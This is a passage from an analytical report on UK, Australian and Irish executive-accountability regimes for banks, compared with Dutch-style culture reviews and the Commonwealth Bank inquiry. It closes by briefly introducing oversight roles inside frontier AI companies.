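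Executives may expect to answer for results even though the "reasonable steps" standard concerns how they acted. Cases usually begin after something has gone wrong, so investigators know the outcome before they examine the process. Australia's CPS 511 also requires boards to consider bad outcomes for customers when they set bonuses.

Thinking harder does not always lead to a better decision. Lerner and Tetlock reported that accountable people can give more weight to irrelevant information and may prefer compromise options, which are easier to defend. If Okoro must choose among three suppliers, he can justify the mid-priced one most easily, even if only the most expensive one can restore the payment system quickly. Hall (2015) also lists squandered resources and flawed performance evaluations among the harms that studies have linked to accountability.

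Many of these experiments gave people a short task with little at stake, so they cannot show how large the effects are inside a bank. They do suggest a problem with the managers' request for more guidance. A complete list of reasonable steps would show managers what their audience wants to read, and they would write their records to match it. Without a list, they will keep too many records. Worked examples may be the best compromise, because a manager has to think about how an example applies.

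### What banks say about the burden

Surveys and interviews confirm that the paperwork exists, but none of them measures how much of it is defensive. The banking trade body UK Finance (2019) collected responses from almost 60 senior managers at more than 25 institutions. According to its blog post *SMCR*, some respondents thought the regime had created too much complexity and "a focus on recording decisions and actions" instead of a broader look at culture.

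The FCA found signs of the same problem among certified staff. Banks used several checks to assess whether these employees were fit for their jobs, but most could not show that the assessments worked. Many also could not explain what a breach of the Conduct Rules would look like in their own business. Their records could presumably show that the training and assessments had taken place without showing that anyone had learned much from them.

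According to HM Treasury, firms consulted on reform in 2025 said they had to update statements of responsibilities for temporary delegations, changes in reporting lines and interim cover. Some repeated the same work for several companies in one group. Firms also said they had to report disciplinary action for minor breaches of the Conduct Rules without knowing what regulators did with the information.

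Paperwork is a greater burden for smaller firms, which have fewer staff to share it. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), which included a survey of 140 banks and insurers, found that most firms thought the regime was proportionate, but medium-sized and smaller firms were less convinced.

Banks have an interest in complaining about regulation, so the Australian evidence is useful because it comes from academics. In *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line*, Canestrari-Soh (2021) describes research with Sheedy on BEAR, involving 41 bankers at 15 banks. The drawback the bankers mentioned most often was the work of documenting reasonable steps. The researchers found that the drawbacks mattered less in practice than people had predicted, and the bankers described substantial benefits.

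The UK's October 2026 proposals would remove required paperwork but keep the duty to take reasonable steps, so executives would still have a reason to keep private files. Some files might grow. A&O Shearman says managers could use reporting frameworks to demonstrate accountability, so a chief executive who took over responsibility for retail lending from Marsh would want regular written assurances from her. Katten also expects firms will still have to document their own assessments of staff. The FCA's estimate of the savings may therefore be too high if it leaves out what executives do to protect themselves.

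### Recruitment and stress

Before the SMCR started, some people worried that good candidates would refuse senior jobs. Most firms told the PRA that the regime had not stopped them recruiting the people they needed. Some found it harder to hire from outside finance, particularly in IT and digital services, where skilled people are in demand anyway and less familiar with the regime. The FCA heard similar reports from some firms.

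The most negative evidence concerns international recruitment. Several firms told HM Treasury that individual accountability deterred foreign candidates, especially Americans. These firms also blamed slow approvals, delays in criminal records checks, difficulty getting references from abroad, and the rules on deferring bonuses. It is hard to know how much each mattered. The Treasury also asked directly about obstacles, so firms that had met some were likely to respond.

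Banks may also choose candidates who resemble the previous holder of the job because they expect regulators to approve them. Several people raised this concern with the PRA, which had too little data to confirm or reject it. Banks were also nervous about hiring anyone whose regulatory reference contained a critical comment, and the PRA wondered whether firms were using references too punitively. Marsh, in the illustration, would therefore lose more from even a modest mistake, which gives her a stronger reason to avoid risk and keep a file.

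There is less evidence of stress. Some firms told the FCA that a culture of fear in the early days of the regime had largely gone, which they credited to their own efforts to encourage open challenge and the regulators' collaborative approach. Canestrari-Soh likewise reports little sign that BEAR caused excessive fear or stress, or made it difficult to recruit and keep executives.

In Sheedy's early results, registered accountable persons felt the most accountable, meaning they had the strongest expectation of having to justify their decisions and bear the consequences. People who felt more accountable did not report excessive work stress. According to The Risk Coalition, stress was associated with a poor risk culture, in which executives saw a gap between what the bank claimed to value and what it did. Such a culture could plausibly cause stress, since an executive who answers for a risk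 but cannot get money to fix it has good reason to worry. But the results show only an association, and stressed people may judge their employer more harshly.

All of this evidence comes from people and firms that stayed in the industry. Nobody has counted the candidates who turned down a named role or the executives who left because of one, so the effect on recruitment could be larger than it looks. But most banks reported no problem with unfilled posts, which they would have noticed if many candidates were refusing.

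### Lost risk-taking

If the illustration is right, some worthwhile products never reach the market. The FCA found that banks had tightened their approval of new products and businesses, which might have made them more risk averse and more careful about innovation. It did not consider this a bad result if firms got the balance right.

Jones wrote for Reuters that the UK Finance survey showed banks had become more cautious about taking risks. UK Finance presented a changed attitude to risk as one of the regime's achievements. The law firm Freshfields commented that a more risk-averse industry should not be surprising, given the incidents that had led to the regime.

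Whether this caution is good depends on what the banks stopped doing. If Calder decides not to sell loan insurance to self-employed customers who could never claim on it, the regime has worked. If it decides not to lend to self-employed people at all because their incomes are harder to document, those customers lose out and no regulator will investigate why. People who are refused a loan, or who would have bought an abandoned product, have no case to bring, so regulators hear much less about these losses than about executives' mistakes.

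None of the surveys compares the products banks launched before and after 2016, or compares banks with similar lenders outside the regime. Other rules introduced after the crisis also discouraged risk. According to Linklaters, the UK Finance survey indicated that many senior managers rarely considered the consequences they might face under the SMCR, which is evidence against strong personal deterrence. Such managers are not making Marsh's calculation every time they approve a product, but the tighter approval processes would slow them down whether or not they think about the penalties.

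### Which records are worth keeping

The main reply to complaints about paperwork is that records also help people make decisions and help regulators investigate, which is true of some records. Firms told the PRA that the SMCR had improved handovers between senior staff and made boards' responsibilities clearer. UK Finance's *Stocktaking the Senior Managers Regime* called responsibilities maps "immensely useful", although UK Finance thought it disproportionate to notify the FCA of every change immediately. The lack of a clear record of the FSA's key meeting on HBOS showed that investigators also benefit from records.

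But more records do not necessarily help. The 2 million documents gathered over HBOS led to no action, and the many consultants' reports on TSB's migration did not protect Abarca, because the PRA looked at what he had done about the warnings. An executive who understood that case would spend less time collecting assurances and more time following up on doubtful ones.

The most useful record is probably a short note that the executive writes before deciding. Okoro's note on a software update could set out what might fail, which tests are unfinished, who disagrees and why he wants to go ahead anyway. Writing two pages would take little time and make him consider the objections while he can still change his mind. The note would also give a future regulator evidence of his reasoning that he could not have shaped to fit the outcome. A bank could require such notes only for decisions above a certain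 size, so that they do not become another routine form.

Regulators could reduce the demand for other records by showing managers what is enough, since Abarca's case shows only what is too little. They could publish anonymous summaries of investigations they closed because the manager had acted reasonably, including cases in which the bank had broken the rules. This would weaken managers' fear of being judged in hindsight and avoid the exhaustive list that the FCA rightly distrusts. It would take some staff time, and regulators would have to disguise the firms carefully.

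Some of the required paperwork can be cut with little loss. According to Vixio's *Regulatory Impact Summary*, since April 2026 banks have been able to email certificates, combine the annual check with a staff appraisal, and do less work where nothing has changed. The October proposal to stop sending updated statements to regulators goes further than necessary. An annual filing would save almost as much work and still leave the regulator with a dated copy that the bank could not alter or discard.

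More flexible approvals could help with recruitment. Regulators can already approve someone for a limited time or with conditions, but they rarely do so because it triggers formal warning notices that can stigmatise the candidate. HM Treasury says the government plans to let firms apply for such approvals themselves. Calder could then hire a technology specialist for an 18-month migration without either side treating the time limit as a criticism of the specialist.

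A small but probable penalty makes an executive careful without making every ambitious project look dangerous, and a partial bonus cut is easier to apply than a ban. The illustration suggests that an executive's average loss should be proportional to the harm, and that records should reduce that loss only if the steps they describe made the harm less likely. Regulators cannot calculate this precisely, but they can ask whether each document in an executive's defence changed anything the bank did.

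## What surveys, interviews and outcome data show about executives' conduct

Most bankers surveyed say that accountability regimes made senior executives more careful. Nobody appears to have measured whether the regimes reduced rule-breaking or harm to customers. The surveys and interviews are still useful, especially where people described specific changes or gave unflattering answers about themselves.

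### Interviews with Australian bankers

The most detailed research covers BEAR, Australia's first regime. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (2023) combined a survey with 41 interviews in 15 organisations. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh concluded that BEAR made senior executives feel more accountable, and that these executives then managed risk more actively and diligently. They consider this consistent with earlier experiments on accountability, such as those Lerner and Tetlock reviewed.

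According to Banking Day's *Embracing the BEAR*, a press report on an early version of the study, the accountable persons interviewed said they spent more time checking the areas they answered for and monitored the people under them in a more structured way. Some directors said their boards had become more disciplined. Canestrari-Soh adds that committees had less groupthink because members knew that an individual would be accountable for the decision.

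Working out who was responsible for what also helped. Macquarie University's *Risk Governance*, a set of slides on the research, quotes an interviewee whose bank found overlaps in executives' responsibilities by writing five or six case studies and discussing them for several hours with its accountable persons. Interviewees found technology and data management the hardest areas to assign. The invented Calder Bank had the same problem when responsibility for changes to its payment screening was not clearly assigned to either of two executives.

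In all, 65% of respondents told the researchers that their organisation's culture had improved, so about a third did not report an improvement.

The 41 interviewees were executives in risk, compliance and assurance, and 18 of them were accountable persons. At Calder, the researchers would have spoken to the chief risk officer and her staff, but probably not to Anna Marsh, who decides how the bank sells its loans. Risk and compliance executives are good witnesses because they see what other departments do. But BEAR also gave them more influence, since one of its reported benefits was that senior managers consulted them more. They can say that Marsh now asks for their opinion, but are less able to judge whether she would have made the same decision without it.

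The researchers relied on what people told them and did not observe decisions directly. Their project began in March 2020, when BEAR already covered every bank, so interviewees had to remember how their colleagues had behaved before it. All 15 organisations were banks subject to BEAR, so there was no uncovered group for comparison. In the early survey results, registered accountable persons felt the most accountable, but they were also among the most senior people and may have felt that way before 2018.

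BEAR brought greater benefits at banks that adopted it enthusiastically, according to Canestrari-Soh. This is consistent with the regime working, but those banks may also have been better run and might have improved anyway.

The most tangible change came after the money-laundering case against Westpac in late 2019, when other banks reviewed their controls and spent more on them. Canestrari-Soh argues that BEAR amplified this response because executives feared facing the same consequences, and that banks approved spending they might have refused before the regime. Banks would have had reason to check their controls after a rival lost its chief executive even without BEAR, so it is hard to say how much of the extra spending the regime caused. Canestrari-Soh also warns that the effect might fade as executives forget the scandals.

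### The PRA's survey of UK firms

In early 2020 the PRA sent a voluntary survey to 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. One part went to the senior manager who oversaw the SMCR in each firm, and the other to the staff who ran it. Among those who answered, 94% of the senior managers and 96% of the staff teams said the regime had meaningfully improved the industry's behaviour.

The teams also reported how the regime had affected particular areas of their own firms:

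| Area | Firms reporting a positive effect |
|---|---|
| Handovers between senior staff | 94% |
| Compliance and ethics training | 85% |
| Clarity of board responsibilities | 79% |
| Culture | 71% |
| Misconduct reporting | 61% |
| Whistleblowing procedures | 47% |
| Retention of staff | 17% |

The figures are highest for things a firm can largely achieve by writing a document or running a course, and much lower for whistleblowing, which depends on whether staff trust their managers. This suggests the regime did more to improve how firms organise themselves than to make staff feel safe raising problems, although most firms still reported some effect on culture.

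The PRA advised caution because it was asking the firms it supervises about its own rules. The respondents were also responsible for making the SMCR work in their firms, so reporting that it had achieved nothing would have reflected badly on them. They were less positive about their own behaviour than about the industry's. Among the senior managers, 83% said the regime had improved their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues, and 14% said nothing had changed.

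A private poll of nearly 200 senior finance executives, run by the advisory firm Duff & Phelps a year after the regime started, found less enthusiasm. City AM's *It's a thumbs up from the City* reports that 55% thought the regime's impact had been positive and 15% negative. The poll also included alternative investment firms, most of which were not yet subject to the regime, and some respondents may have thought it was too early to tell. Even so, the gap between 55% and 94% is large enough to suggest that executives' answers depend partly on who is asking.

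Lindsay Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, pointed out that the PRA's sample was less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 firms it regulates. A sample of 120 firms can still represent the rest if the regulator chooses them well, and 86% of those invited took part. Better evidence of bias is that everyone Reid interviewed asked to remain anonymous because discussing SMCR compliance is sensitive. People that cautious with a journalist are unlikely to be fully frank with their regulator.

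The survey's less flattering answers are easier to believe. Half the firms said the industry had become more averse to risk, and some attributed this partly to uncertainty about which records the regulators expected. Firms have an interest in complaining about paperwork, but they had little reason to report greater risk aversion to the PRA unless they believed it.

The PRA also surveyed its own supervisors in 2019, and about 70% said the SMCR had helped them hold individuals to account. After important meetings, supervisors increasingly wrote to firms to ask which senior manager would deal with a particular risk. An executive whom the PRA has asked to fix a bank's recovery plans has a strong reason to do so even if no investigation follows. This use of the regime leaves almost no public record, so penalty counts don't capture it.

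### How often executives think about penalties

For a 2019 study, UK Finance and the law firm Ashurst collected nearly 2,000 data points from only about 60 senior managers and their firms. According to Linklaters, 88% of the senior managers said the SMCR had meaningfully changed the industry's behaviour. Many of them rarely considered the regulatory consequences they could face.

These two answers can both be true if the regime works mainly through executives' routine duties. Marsh might read the complaints report every month because her statement of responsibilities covers complaints and the risk committee asks her about them, without ever thinking about a fine. The regime would then have changed her work by making clear which problems she was responsible for. Linklaters partly supports this reading. It notes that regulators had concluded only one case against an individual by then, and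 argues that the threat of enforcement alone was unlikely to have changed the industry's culture.

Managers may also have reported a change because they had heard so often about one in the industry, although little had changed in their own work. Survey answers alone cannot show whether routines really changed, but a researcher could check by comparing minutes. If Marsh's habits have changed, minutes from after 2016 should show her asking more questions about complaints than minutes from before.

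The Australian research gives more weight to fear, since other banks spent money after seeing what happened to Westpac's executives. Perhaps executives rarely think about penalties until someone they know loses a job. If so, occasional prominent cases would influence them more than frequent small ones, and the effect would weaken during a long period without a case.

The FCA was more cautious about the regime's influence on culture, and could not tell from its 2019 interviews how far the two were linked. It found that most banks had started to work on their culture before the SMCR began, because of past misconduct, new pay rules and the requirement to separate retail banking from investment banking. Firms said the regime was affecting how senior managers thought, but the FCA found that it mainly helped firms improve their controls. Some firms had been less successful at applying the rules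 below senior manager level.

The FCA did not check interviewees' answers against documents. It considered the results broadly representative because people at different firms gave similar answers. But firms that used the same advisers and attended the same industry events would also tend to give similar answers, so the agreement is weak evidence that the answers were accurate.

Academic lawyers have been less positive than the banks. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, concluded that the regime could improve banking culture but that "inconsistent messaging and irresolute application" were limiting it. Hickman based this judgement on the regime's design and how the authorities had applied it, not on measurements of how bankers behaved. Research summarised on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2024) found that the SMCR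 had made senior managers feel more responsible, while debate continued about its enforcement and its effect on culture.

### What employees say about their leaders

Ordinary employees have less reason than executives to praise the regime, so their survey answers may be the best independent evidence available. The Banking Standards Board, which worked to improve behaviour at its member banks and building societies, surveyed their staff every year. The share who agreed that senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019.

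The question closely matches what the SMCR was meant to change. The Financial Services Culture Board, as the Board was later called, reported that this was one of the two largest improvements among the survey's 36 questions. The other was in the share of staff who thought their leaders meant what they said, which also rose by eight points, to 70%. If staff had just become happier with their employers overall, their answers to the other questions should have improved as much.

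But the survey cannot show what caused the improvement. The survey began in the same year as the SMCR, so there is no earlier trend to compare it with. The Board also added new firms over time, which could have raised the average if their staff had better opinions of their leaders. Most of the gain came in the first year. This could mean that the SMCR prompted executives to improve at the start, or it could reflect a brief effort to look good while the new rules were attracting attention. Out-Law reported that one year's survey showed no improvement on the previous one, and that the Board thought firms might have exhausted the "easy wins".

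### Pay cuts, reported breaches and fines

The PRA had some data on what firms did as well as what they said. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious risk events that led them to cut the bonus of someone responsible. The SMCR began in 2016, and if it had made boards stricter, the number or size of the cuts might have risen after that, but the PRA could not confirm any additional effect. The PRA's rules on adjusting bonuses were already in force, and boards may already have been using them as much as they intended to.

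Firms also reported few disciplinary cases under the Conduct Rules. In the regime's first four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers and 104 about certified staff. There were about 7,850 senior management functions at the time, so firms made roughly one report about a senior manager for every 490 posts. The PRA called the number modest. Yet 94% of firms in its survey said the regime had made it easier, at least occasionally, to hold individuals to account.

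Part of the explanation may be that firms deal with executives informally, for instance by cutting their bonus or moving them to another job. More seriously, a firm might agree with a departing executive not to record a breach. The PRA reminded firms that they must report disciplinary action whatever they have agreed with the employee.

Fines on banks are an even worse measure of current conduct. UK regulators fined banks much less in the years after 2016 than in 2014 and 2015, but the earlier totals included huge penalties for manipulating LIBOR and currency markets. Much of that misconduct took place years before the SMCR, and the totals would have fallen anyway once regulators closed the cases. In Australia, annual penalty totals could wrongly make BEAR look harmful, because Westpac paid its A$1.3 billion penalty two years after BEAR started, although most of its late reports dated from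 before the regime.

The number of reported breaches is also an ambiguous measure of conduct. An executive who starts checking an area properly will find problems that their predecessor missed, so a successful regime could increase reported breaches in its first years.

Other reforms affected banks at the same time as the SMCR, including rules on deferring bonuses and a limit on their size. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, a Bank of England paper, describes these measures as attempts to curb excessive risk-taking, which is also one of the purposes of an accountability regime. *AFME UK Finance response to PRA FCA DP123* (2023), from two industry bodies, attributes better conduct partly to the SMCR's Conduct Rules and the training on them, but describes this as part of a wider change in the culture of UK banks.

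### How the staggered starts could help

The SMCR covered every UK bank from the same day, which left no similar British banks outside it for comparison. But researchers could compare firms that became subject to the rules at different times, because the SMCR's start dates differed between sectors and BEAR began a year earlier for large Australian banks than for small ones.

A difference-in-differences comparison measures how much an outcome changed in a group covered by a new rule, and how much it changed over the same period in a similar group not yet covered. The difference between the two changes estimates the rule's effect, provided that both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule.

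No published study appears to use this method to measure how the start of BEAR or the SMCR affected bank risk, misconduct costs, complaints or executive departures. The method is practical for bank rules, and economists have used it to study the UK's abolition of the bonus cap by comparing quarterly figures for UK and EU banks before and after the announcements. Comparing UK and EU banks would work badly for the SMCR, because the UK voted to leave the EU three months after the regime began.

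UK mortgages allow a better comparison. Banks came under the SMCR in March 2016, but non-bank mortgage lenders joined only in December 2019. Both sell similar loans, and customers of both can complain. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

| Complaints per 1,000 mortgages | Before March 2016 | 2016 to 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Other mortgage lenders | 9 | 8 | −1 |
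| Estimated effect of the SMCR | | | −2 |

Complaints about banks fell by three, but judging by the other lenders, one of those three would probably have disappeared without the regime, perhaps because interest rates or the rules for all lenders had changed. A study of banks alone would wrongly attribute the whole fall to the regime.

The estimate would be too low if the other lenders started preparing early. The Treasury announced the extension in October 2015, which gave them four years' notice. The estimate would be too high if complaints about banks were falling for reasons that affected only banks, such as the separation of retail from investment banking. Researchers could partly check this by looking at whether the two groups were already moving apart before 2016, which would make the comparison unreliable.

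Several other comparisons are possible, each with its own difficulty:

| Groups | Period when the regime covered only the first group | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Large and small Australian banks | July 2018 to June 2019 | There were only four large banks, and a royal commission was investigating misconduct at the time |
| Australian banks and insurers | July 2018 to March 2025 | They run different businesses, and BEAR already covered insurers that belonged to a bank's group |
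| UK banks and insurers | March 2016 to December 2018 | A similar regime already covered insurers' senior executives |

The one-year gap between when the rules took effect at large and small Australian banks seems to offer the cleanest comparison, since the firms do similar work under the same regulator, but with only four large banks, one scandal could decide the result. A year is also too short to detect misconduct like Westpac's, which took years to come to light. Complaints or executive departures would show up sooner, but a rise in departures might mean that boards were removing executives who had neglected their duties, or that capable people were leaving to avoid the risk.

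UK insurers could still help answer the narrower question of what certification achieved. Their senior executives already had similar duties, so the main change for insurers in December 2018 was certification of the staff below them. Researchers could compare complaints or disciplinary cases at insurers and banks before and after that date. The pandemic would limit them to little more than a year of clean data, and banks and insurers sell different products. But even a rough estimate would be useful to the FCA and the PRA while they consult on abolishing certification.

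## Named executives compared with culture reviews

No published study appears to compare banks under an accountability regime with similar banks that had only culture reviews, so it is uncertain which changed conduct more. There is stronger evidence that accountability regimes changed how executives work, because the surveys and interviews about them cover more than a hundred firms. The evidence on culture reviews covers fewer banks and comes largely from the supervisors who carried them out. Culture reviews are better at explaining why a bank keeps making the same mistakes. There is no good evidence that either has reduced harm to customers.

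### How a culture review works

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, began supervising behaviour and culture in 2011, after a run of incidents convinced it that sound financial ratios were not enough. Its reviewers, who include psychologists, study a group rather than individuals, usually a bank's executive board or the supervisory board above it. After surveys and interviews, they watch a board meeting to check their impressions. According to DNB, they ask whether the board arranges for anyone to argue against a proposal, and whether it involves risk and audit staff in important decisions in time. They then present their findings to the board, press for changes and return later to see what has changed.

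DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) describes two banks with the same visible problems. Both made decisions slowly, failed to act on integrity problems DNB had pointed out, and had boards split into hostile camps. At one bank, the directors disagreed about how much influence the commercial departments should have relative to the staff who control risk. At the other, they disagreed about whether the bank needed loyal, long-serving leaders or newcomers. Making one director responsible for faster decisions would not have resolved either disagreement.

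### Five points of comparison

| | Named executives | Culture reviews |
|---|---|---|
| What they detect | Areas that nobody is responsible for and, after a failure, whether the responsible person took reasonable steps | Habits and beliefs that stop responsible people from acting |
| When they act | The duty applies all the time, but penalties follow failures | Early in principle, but usually after warning signs |
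| Whom they move | Individual senior executives | Groups, usually boards |
| Evidence of change | Surveys and interviews across many firms | Supervisors' own accounts, interviews and reports by independent reviewers |
| Cost | Paperwork at every firm, every year | Skilled reviewers, for a few firms at a time |

Named-executive regimes and culture reviews differ less in timing in practice than in theory. DNB's *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture* gives early detection of risky behaviour as a reason for culture reviews. But in 2023, when DNB looked back at the 19 banks it had examined since 2015, it said existing concerns had prompted most of the examinations.

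DNB found that most of these banks had tried to improve how they made decisions, and that staff at about half of them saw senior managers as role models. About half overestimated their own risk culture, including one whose senior managers thought they were "invincible" at managing risk. DNB was evaluating its own work, and it had chosen banks whose problems were already visible, so some would probably have improved without a review.

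Outside researchers were more cautious. *To catch a frisbee* (Smeehuijzen, Conley and colleagues, 2018) drew on 25 interviews with DNB staff, senior people at supervised firms and outsiders. Conley, Williams and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* that bankers had generally responded well but that the "tangible effect remains unproven". They also doubted whether the method would work in larger banking systems with a different business culture. One chief executive told them that his board settled its disagreements before the meeting DNB was due to watch, in case DNB misread them.

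Laws that name executives and culture reviews both focus on the top of a bank. Some Dutch bankers thought this was a mistake, and one called middle managers the most important agents of change. Reviewers can choose to look at lower levels of staff, but a law that names executives stops at a fixed level.

Culture reviews are cheap for each bank but hard to extend to a whole industry. FINSIA, a professional body for finance in Australia and New Zealand, reported that a DNB team of 13 had carried out about 100 assessments in eight years. If the team was that size throughout, each assessment took about one person-year of work, not counting the bank's own time. At that pace, the team would need about 120 years to assess the roughly 1,500 firms the PRA regulates. The SMCR covers all of them at once, but costs firms hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

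### The Commonwealth Bank inquiry

Australia applied both a culture review and an executive accountability regime to its largest bank within two months. On 1 May 2018, APRA (2018) published the report of an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank and accepted an enforceable undertaking from the bank to fix its weaknesses. BEAR started for the large banks on 1 July.

APRA had announced the inquiry in August 2017, after a decade of scandals. Commonwealth Bank had mis-sold investment loans, charged for financial advice it did not give, and sold insurance with an outdated definition of a heart attack. AUSTRAC, the anti-money-laundering agency, had also taken legal action against it. In *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2018), the three panel members, Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, examined how the bank made decisions and why problems persisted. Their team held more than 90 interviews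 and 11 focus groups, reviewed over 10,000 documents, and received about 6,000 replies to a survey of nearly 10,000 staff.

On paper, the bank already had much of what an accountability regime requires. Accountability was one of its five official values, and under its policy, managers remained accountable for work they delegated. Over 90% of staff who answered the survey agreed that the bank had clearly communicated their responsibilities for managing risk.

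The panel often could not find anyone who accepted responsibility for particular failures. Several heads of business units had worried about money-laundering controls between 2014 and 2016, and internal auditors had issued three reports rated "Red". One executive told the inquiry that a team in the risk function was accountable for fixing the problem, although the bank's own rules made business units responsible for the risks they created. The bank introduced a system for recording collateral in 2006, but it still had no business owner when auditors examined it in 2014. Managers were still arguing about who should own it the next year, until the chief executive named two people.

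Laker and colleagues blamed these failures mainly on culture. Executives trusted each other too much to challenge one another, consulted so widely that it was unclear who decided, and accepted good intentions as an excuse. The panel also blamed the bank's divided structure, its reluctance to cut bonuses and its poor reporting on whether managers had fixed known problems.

BEAR would have covered part of this, because it requires a bank to register someone as responsible for anti-money laundering. But if Commonwealth Bank had chosen a risk executive, the heads of business units might have been even surer that the problem was someone else's responsibility. The panel therefore wrote its own accountability principles for the bank to apply in addition to BEAR. They make the head of a business unit responsible for the risks of the unit's products from start to finish, even when another department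 does some of the work.

The panel's findings also show the limits of a survey alone. Staff at the bank generally felt safe reporting problems, which many culture reviews would count as a success, but managers then repeatedly extended deadlines or marked problems as solved and later had to reopen them.

### What happened after 2018

APRA made Commonwealth Bank hold an extra A$1 billion of capital until the bank had dealt with the findings. Commonwealth Bank's *CBA receives APRA endorsement for plan to address recommendations of Prudential Inquiry* (2018) says the bank also told APRA how the findings would affect current and former executives' pay. The inquiry therefore had personal consequences that did not depend on BEAR.

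APRA halved the extra capital requirement in November 2020 after finding significant progress. According to Commonwealth Bank's *CBA progress against RAP* (2020), this raised the bank's main capital ratio by 0.17 percentage points, so the full requirement had lowered the ratio by about a third of a point. Commonwealth Bank (2021) announced that the independent reviewer, Promontory Australia, had assessed every part of the plan as complete and effective by 30 September 2021. APRA (2022) removed the remaining A$500 million a year later.

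Kavanagh reported in *CBA completes remedial action plan* Promontory's view that responsibilities and the ownership of risks had become clearer. This is good evidence that the bank changed, but the inquiry and BEAR were both meant to produce this result. The bank also had a new chief executive and had started repairs before the inquiry, and the royal commission was questioning the whole industry. Nobody can separate the review's effect from the law's, and the extra capital may have mattered as much as either.

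Other Australian banks are a poor comparison group because APRA soon put them under similar pressure. FX News Group's *Australian regulator removes NAB's operational risk capital add-on* reports that APRA asked 36 large banks, insurers and pension trustees to assess their own risk governance after the inquiry. In July 2019 APRA imposed A$500 million of extra capital on National Australia Bank over weaknesses in the bank's assessment. The self-assessments overlapped with the first year of BEAR, so they also complicate the comparison between large and small banks.

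Registering executives did not quickly fix accountability at Westpac. Broker News' *APRA lifts $500m capital add-on as Westpac completes risk overhaul* reports that an APRA investigation in 2020, when Westpac had been under BEAR for about two years, found significant weaknesses in the bank's culture, governance and accountability frameworks. Many of these weaknesses probably dated from before 2018, so the finding is evidence only against a fast effect.

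### Ireland's sequence

Ireland left a longer gap between its culture review and its accountability rules for executives. Its five main retail banks had action plans from the 2018 review for about five years before their executives' new duties took effect in December 2023.

The gap between the 2018 review and the law could have shown what a review achieves by itself. Supervisors could have repeated the review just before the law started, to measure the change under the action plans, and again a few years later. PA Consulting reported that the Central Bank intends to publish an assessment of the new framework after three years. Without a measurement from 2023, it will be hard to separate the effect of the law from improvements already under way.

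A law followed the review, but this is weak evidence that the review fell short, because the regulator had already wanted the law.

### Three views of which matters more

Supporters of naming executives argue that a review ends with findings, and somebody has to act on them. Many of the panel's 35 recommendations to Commonwealth Bank were for things that an accountability regime supplies, such as clear ownership of risks and smaller bonuses for executives who fail to fix problems. A law also covers banks that reviewers have no time to visit. Commonwealth Bank disregarded its own accountability policy, which is a reason not to expect too much from documents, although no regulator could punish an executive for breaching that policy.

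Supporters of culture reviews can point to ASB, Commonwealth Bank's New Zealand subsidiary. After a risk failure, ASB cut a general manager's bonus to zero and reduced the pay of people who could have noticed the problem earlier, including its chief executive. It needed no Australian law to do this, and its parent rarely did the same. This is only one example, but it suggests that a bank's habits determine whether managers enforce the rules they already have. More broadly, *Bank safety culture, risk taking and misconduct* found that banks with a safety-oriented culture were less likely to face enforcement action, and used differences between states to argue that culture was a cause. This makes culture a sensible target, but it does not show that a supervisor's review would change it.

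Wayne Byres, who chaired APRA when it set up the inquiry, thinks supervisors still neglect culture. He told Starling Insights, the publishing arm of a company that sells tools for managing culture risk, that work on culture too often sits "at the margins of the supervisory playbook". Steven Maijoor, DNB's chair of supervision, is more cautious, though DNB pioneered the method. In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, he said he was careful not to focus too much on culture, because governance affects how people behave.

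His remark is close to the third view, that each tool works only with the other. The best evidence for this view comes from the Dutch interviews. A lawyer who advises boards told Conley and colleagues that supervisory boards had begun to ask tougher questions because of DNB's reviews. But the lawyer thought much less would have changed if directors had not believed that a bad review could make them lose DNB's approval as fit for office. DNB staff said there was no direct link between the reviews and its approval of directors. Even so, the belief gave each director a personal stake in a review of the whole group.

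Culture reviews and accountability regimes each seem able to help without the other. By DNB's account, banks improved although the EU had no dedicated accountability regime, and bankers at 15 Australian organisations credited BEAR with improvements. The evidence also fits the claim that each makes the other more useful. A review can show a named executive which habits are blocking the work, and the executive's legal duty makes the findings harder to ignore.

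Combining individual accountability with culture reviews could make executives more guarded with reviewers. The Commonwealth Bank inquiry anonymised what executives said in its culture interviews. Supervisors could also keep such interviews from enforcement staff and send the bank only a letter of findings, to avoid exposing anyone who spoke frankly.

### A study that could decide

The UK could test what culture reviews add to an accountability regime, because the SMCR already covers nearly every financial firm. If supervisors planned to review 40 similar firms, they could draw lots to decide which 20 went first. The other 20 would serve as a comparison group. At DNB's pace, the first 20 reviews would take about a year and a half.

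Ireland could test whether naming responsible executives and reviewing culture strengthen each other. SEAR, the part of its law that requires statements of responsibilities, covers about 150 firms, while the conduct standards cover all regulated firms. Supervisors could review the culture of randomly chosen firms both inside and outside SEAR. A useful measure would be the number of serious audit findings a firm has left unresolved past their deadline, which were a persistent problem at Commonwealth Bank. The figures below are invented and show the average change in that number per firm over two years.

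| | No review | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct standards only | −1 | −3 |
| Conduct standards and SEAR | −4 | −9 |

One overdue finding would disappear without either tool. A review alone removes two more, and SEAR alone removes three more. If the tools worked independently, overdue findings would fall by six at firms with both. They fall by nine, so the remaining three come from combining the tools. A fall of about four would mean that reviews add nothing once SEAR is in place.

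Drawing lots would make the comparison of reviews fair, but nobody assigned firms to SEAR at random. Researchers would need to compare similar firms just inside and just outside its scope, and there may be too few for a precise answer. Firms might also close audit findings without fixing the underlying problem, as Commonwealth Bank sometimes did, so supervisors would have to check a sample of closed findings themselves.

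## Safety officers and committees inside AI companies

When a bank has a problem, its supervisor can ask which senior manager will fix it. The companies that train the most capable AI models have also given people and committees responsibility for safety, but they wrote the rules for these roles themselves and can change them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that all of them included some form of internal or external oversight. Among the largest developers, Anthropic goes furthest in assigning this oversight to one person.

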